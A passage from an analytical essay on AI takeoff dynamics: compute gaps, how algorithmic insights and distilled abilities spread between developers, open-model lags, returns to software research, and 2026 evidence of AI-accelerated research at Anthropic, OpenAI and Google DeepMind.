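Gaps in compute of this size are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek's experience resembles the small team's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares its V3 model with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while training Llama took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek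 also published its methods, so developers with more chips could use them.

### How much compute past insights needed

A small team can't exploit an insight if it lacks the compute to find it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 pretraining innovations in the Llama and DeepSeek models and estimated the compute used in the original papers. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s.

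The transformer was among the innovations that needed little compute to develop. The published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 at 10^15 operations a second could repeat them in about 11 hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were better ways of doing the same arithmetic and didn't require a full training run. But some of these needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many processors, used hardware nearly 600 times as powerful as the transformer team's.

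Barnett also found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOPs and about 1,000 H100s. That is only a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used, but far more than the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet.

These figures cover only the experiments that researchers reported. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developing past innovations therefore took more compute than the figures show, although researchers with less compute might have found more efficient ways to test their ideas.

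Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that these advances accounted for perhaps 99% of the total gain. His article draws on work he did with Sanderson and colleagues, in which they trained small models to test a few scale-invariant and scale-dependent advances. Three scale-invariant ones, including layer normalisation, together gave a gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no benefit.

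The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sanderson and colleagues classify an advance by the scale at which its main benefits appear and accept that researchers may first discover it in small experiments. Barnett's figure for the transformer fits this, since the idea took little compute to find and test but enormous training runs to use fully. Josephson's evidence about the resources needed for development is weaker. His team's models had only about 165 million parameters, and the classification of the biggest advances, including the transformer, came largely from published work. A small team could therefore still make an important discovery, but it might not know how important it is.

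### Why bigger experiments make ideas easier to find

Gundlach and colleagues infer from their scaling experiments that developers with the most compute have gained the most from new algorithms. They add that a shortage of compute also makes good ideas harder to recognise, because an advance that depends on scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test.

The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that "small" now means something different at a leading company, where an experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with a GPT-4-sized training run but costs far more than most independent researchers can afford. If he is right, the big developers have an advantage in discovery because they can afford many medium-sized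 tests, without having to try each idea at full scale.

Forethought instead concludes that growing compute makes these advances easier for everyone to find. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a clumsy version might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, but even the clumsy version would be an obvious improvement. At the scale of 2017, researchers needed more skill or luck to recognize the improvement.

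"Everyone" here has to mean everyone who can run experiments at the necessary scale. Several companies that expand at a similar pace would reach that scale at about the same time, so a company that found the method first could expect others to find it independently, which would shorten its lead even if nobody leaked anything. However, an advance that people overlook while compute grows will have a larger effect when somebody finally finds it. In Forethought's example, a threefold gain today could be a 100-fold gain after years of growth in compute. How quickly others can copy a discovery could therefore matter more when the discovery comes late.

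### How ideas spread

Rivals can learn of an insight without discovering it independently. Researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. Large companies can hire the people who had the idea. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some transfers are illegal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

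A rival can also work out a method from limited public information. After DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the details of the architecture or training, which DeepMind published on the same day the team published its own. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute.

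A release also shows rivals that something is possible, as OpenAI's release of o1 did. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic built its own reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Copying doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up, because large companies can copy too. They read academic papers and can study open models in detail. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A small team with an insight faces the same problem, because the companies best able to use its idea are also well placed to obtain it.

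### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without learning the method behind them. Governments are now in a dispute over it.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it substantially reduced their costs and development times. According to the advisory, the companies used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Anthropic had earlier said, according to Just Security, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI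 and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the day after the advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique commonly used worldwide, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to its scale and to companies evading the terms of use.

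It is much less clear how far distillation explains Chinese progress. The agencies say DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the twelve models they list for it came out after R1's release in January 2025, so those eight could have helped with later versions but not the original. In a more recent case, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. DW reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to offset restrictions on chips.

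Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can increase a developer's effective compute several times over, but probably not tenfold. On that estimate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might cut its effective disadvantage from tenfold to twofold or threefold. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

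Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own reinforcement learning to produce broad reasoning ability. Developers also need access to the stronger model to distill it. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve.

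### How far open models trail

Anyone can download and modify models with openly available weights, so these models give a rough measure of how fast abilities spread. Most of the estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The August figure comes from the UK government's AI institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

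| Published | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The later figures are higher, but they measure narrower abilities, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown. That lag may still be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model for tests they have seen, which might explain the difference.

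All these lags are far shorter than the 3.3 years the small team needed in the worked example. But a four-month lag can still be a substantial gap in ability; Epoch AI put the gap at eight points on its capabilities index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison also covers only released models.

Matching an old model may take much less compute than building it did. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A commenter objected that this estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily improve on those two, but that is weaker evidence of how quickly they could match an efficient leader.

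### When an insight could still give a lasting lead

In the worked example, the small team finds the insight. If the large company finds it instead, the insight multiplies the company's existing compute advantage. With 2 × 10^26 FLOPs and a tenfold gain, the company would be 200 times ahead of the small team and 20 times ahead of a competitor with half its compute. The large company is more likely than the small team to find the insight if bigger experiments make discoveries easier. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

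If the competitor copied the discovery, the company's lead would shrink from 20-fold to twofold, so the company would still need time or secrecy to turn the discovery into a decisive advantage. But the compute gap may grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

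Secrecy could make copying take longer. Leading companies could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would prevent outsiders from distilling them and could hide that a breakthrough had happened. But the companies would lose sales, and they need money to pay for compute. As a less drastic measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter answers when they suspect a customer is distilling their model.

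The evidence that companies are becoming more secretive is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Epoch AI says Meta now plans to eventually offer open versions of its next models. Alibaba keeps its best models closed but releases most of the others, and Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek released R1. Employees can also take ideas with them when they leave, so a company with closed models may still find it hard to protect a simple insight.

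Byrnes's forecast is a more serious challenge, because he expects the decisive method to need very little compute. If 2 × 10^22 FLOPs were enough to train a superintelligence, the small team in the example would have 500 times the compute it needed, and the company's larger data centres would no longer keep it ahead. Barnett's finding that many past innovations came from experiments that used little compute also makes it more plausible that a small team could discover such a method. But thousands of other groups would also have enough compute to use it, so the first team would still need to keep the method secret or win very quickly.

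## How automated research could concentrate small improvements in one developer

A developer could also get far ahead without a great insight. If AI systems do most of its research, they might find thousands of small improvements that its rivals don't have, and each one would make those systems a little better at research. Progress would then come in small steps, as Hanson expects, but the takeoff would still be local.

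### UberTool and its missing users

Hanson described something similar in 2008 with UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools for itself and uses them to make better tools. In a follow-up post he chose Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, as a real precedent. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools to help people think and work together, then used those tools to build the next ones. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, clickable links and shared on-screen document editing, years before most people had seen any of them. But they never came close to dominating the computer industry, and other companies turned the mouse into an ordinary product.

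Hanson's explanation was the usual handicap of a closed project, which misses the many small insights that outside builders and users would supply.

This objection is strong against a closed company with a few hundred employees. It is weaker if the company can run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher, because the copies would form a community of their own that could build tools, use them and find their faults without anyone outside learning of it. The company would still miss whatever it could have learned from customers.

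### How a faster pace becomes a lead

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its closest rival, and automated research lets it work at three times the rival's pace. In a year it makes three years of progress at the old rate, while the rival makes one. Its lead grows from six months to 2.5 years.

If the rival captures 80% of the speed-up by copying the leader's improvements, distilling its models or automating its own research, it works at 2.6 times the old pace, and the lead after a year is only 0.9 years.

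| Share of the speed-up the rival captures | Rival's pace | Lead after one year, in ordinary progress | Time since the leader was at the rival's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 2× | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 80% | 2.6× | 0.9 years | 3.6 months |
| 100% | 3× | 0.5 years | 2 months |

Release dates could easily hide this kind of concentration. In the 80% case, the gap in ability has nearly doubled, yet the rival seems to be catching up because it now matches the leader's old results after 3.6 months instead of six.

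### Returns to software research

The threefold pace in the example is an assumption, and it might not last. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. If the first effect is stronger, research keeps accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to software research, or r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling the cumulative research effort spent on AI software multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

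To double efficiency, a developer has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). But if AI does the research, doubling efficiency also lets the same chips do about twice as much research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster only if r is greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
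|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% longer | 7.7 years | 86 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

Yudkowsky's return on reinvestment has a threshold of one for much the same reason, but r is easier to estimate from historical data.

The value of r also affects how far apart two developers end up. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader six months later and copies nothing. When the leader finishes its first doubling, it is twice as efficient as the follower. If r is 1, the gap stays at a factor of two. If r is 2, the gap reaches a factor of about seven by the time the leader finishes its fifth doubling, less than 11 months after its first. If r is below 1, the gap shrinks. A software intelligence explosion could therefore turn a six-month delay into a large lead, even if nobody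 makes a large discovery.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Many of them assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter now gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and predicts that this correction will raise r several times over. By the newsletter's own definition of r, the increase should be only about twofold if research effort was the same, because a tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is 1.6. That would still move many estimates from below 1 to above it.

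### Compute as a limit

The estimates of r may also be too high because some of the gains attributed to researchers came from larger training runs. For example, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have grown as developers used more compute, without any new ideas. In a software intelligence explosion, compute grows slowly by definition, so this source of progress would mostly disappear.

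Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. In the table, lowering r from 1.2 to 0.6 raises the time for ten doublings from about three years to 86 years. Forethought is generally confident that research will accelerate, but it accepts that constant training compute could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

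Whitfill and Cunningham's economic model, described in METR's *Notes*, allows for an even stricter limit. In its extreme version, algorithms can't usefully outgrow training compute, so an explosion would stall at the level existing data centres could support.

A second limit is the compute available for experiments. AI researchers can think of new methods very quickly, but they need chips to find out which ones work. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. If that is common, a developer can't avoid expensive large-scale tests by adding researchers, whether human or AI.

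METR measured how well AI agents find small improvements on the NanoGPT speedrun. From interviews, it estimated that a skilled person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, at a cost of roughly $2,500. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but they were better value than people only up to a budget of about $3,000 at most, which would buy little more than a 1% speedup from human experts. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less.

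Given these results, agents alone were probably not transforming this kind of research when METR ran the test. But the test used only one small problem that people had already worked hard on, and it did not include people and agents working together. Developers also have stronger models now.

Researchers might get around the compute limits by finding methods that bring large gains at a fixed amount of compute, or by finding so many small scale-invariant improvements that they add up to a large gain. Epoch AI's newsletter says both are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. Better data may be a more promising route. AI abilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and the newsletter calls data a more likely explanation for this than scale-dependent advances. The evidence lowered the newsletter's estimate of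 the chance of a software intelligence explosion, but it still puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year at about 15%.

If compute is the limit on progress, it holds back some developers more than others. The company with the most chips can run the most AI researchers and test the most of their ideas. Scarce compute would slow the takeoff, but it could also concentrate more of the progress in that company.

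### Data as a limit

Language models have improved partly by training on more and better human data, which will be harder to get once AI is better than the people who supply it. Forethought considers how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

The amount of data seems to be the smallest problem. Software progress includes learning the same things from less data, and a developer can reuse a dataset in many experiments.

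Quality is a bigger problem. Today's developers can pay a banker to demonstrate a financial model, or build a practice task from an existing program. Beyond the level of the best people and programs, AI systems would have no examples to copy and would have to create better ones themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Reinforcement learning already produces some solutions better than human ones.

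Forethought calls another obstacle the "paradigm tax". Language models work well with the transformer because they trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote for it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material to train on. Automated researchers might then be better than people at the old methods but worse at the ones they had just invented. They could generate millions of examples of the new method in use, but this would take time and compute.

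The tax might also protect a leading developer. A rival that learned of the new method from a leaked document would still lack those millions of examples, and the method would be harder for its AI systems to use. But a rival that stole the examples or a trained model would avoid much of the tax. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, though it allows for a much tighter limit from compute.

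### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a single developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

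The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks or because its earlier scores were too low.

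METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't judge how well it deals with the limits on compute.

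If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the calculation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose better software and growing compute used to contribute one unit each. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three to raise the total from two to four, so software progress must triple. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding software improvements, tripling the pace with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is roughly four to nine times, but she suggests about ten times for today because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

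Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive, though others at METR dispute even that. These estimates all imply that AI helps a lot, but they vary too much to show whether r is above 1.

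People also disagree about how to interpret the scores. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. The acceleration that METR found might therefore come from large-scale reasoning training, which benefited Anthropic's models a year later than OpenAI's. Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation holds only if it was slow to scale up the training.

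*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research but did not publish the details. METR also thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic's recent progress combines at least one fairly large advance by people with a smaller acceleration from automated research.

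The public scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. METR's estimate of 80% relies mainly on evidence it could not publish, but its access makes the estimate more credible than an outsider's guess. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the result surprised at least one well-informed forecaster.

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of progress because of AI is a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

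### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. If those days were equally valuable, the company would have four times the labour its human researchers provide alone. Under Cotra's assumptions, this would double the pace of software progress and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably keep research from speeding up as much as its activity measures suggest.

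The company measured this activity again in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, takes these results as evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. A shortage of experiment compute could explain the levelling off, but so could researchers running fewer, better or larger experiments, so the results aren't decisive.

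OpenAI's loss data show a much sharper change. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. Pachocki's record covers 13 models, tested on text from OpenAI's own code that they had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

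Larger training runs could also have caused the sevenfold change in the slope, so it doesn't mean research became seven times as productive. Pachocki says an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That suggests he doesn't think automated research has had its main effect on pretraining yet.

Google DeepMind's account of its AI progress changed within two months. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in that progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment.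 In November 2026, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If ideas were getting harder to find, AI might have contributed a great deal just to keep progress steady. Something might also have changed in the weeks between the statements. Either way, an executive's remark is weaker evidence than the October measurements, and this one includes no figure for the speed-up.

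### One developer or several

The evidence from late 2026 looks more like several developers accelerating than one pulling away. Anthropic's benchmark scores and OpenAI's pretraining loss began improving faster within a few months of each other. Anthropic's models may be ahead in some respects, but Grendel1209 thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Each company can also use its own AI systems for research, so rivals can speed up without copying Anthropic's methods.

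If nostalgebraist is right about the earlier trends, they are a useful test of the worked example. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled about a year before Anthropic's did, which should have given it about a year of extra progress at its old rate. That put OpenAI ahead for a while, but Anthropic then caught up and passed it. However, OpenAI sped up because of reasoning training, which rivals could copy, and not because each gain made the next one faster.

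Public comparisons may also miss a widening lead. Companies have stronger models internally than the ones they release, and Mowshowitz quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's estimate that they use about 10,000 times as much compute on their AI systems as ordinary users do. Anthropic's acceleration was clearer when METR included unreleased models. A developer that kept its best research AI to itself could get several months ahead before its competitors knew how far behind they were.

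Anthropic's redactions suggest it is keeping improvements to itself. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic seems to believe it knows useful things its rivals don't. UberTool needed this kind of secrecy, which was missing for most of AI's history. Google published the transformer, for example, and DeepSeek published its recipe for reasoning models.

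But information can only accelerate other developers if they can use it. This fits Hanson's view that good methods transfer between AI projects, and it means Anthropic's advantage would shrink if employees took the methods elsewhere or rivals found them independently. The redactions also don't show how large the advantage is, because a company might redact its spending plans or failed experiments for the same reason.

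OpenAI chose to disclose more about its results. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A competitor can learn from those figures how good OpenAI's models have become, but not which improvements were responsible.
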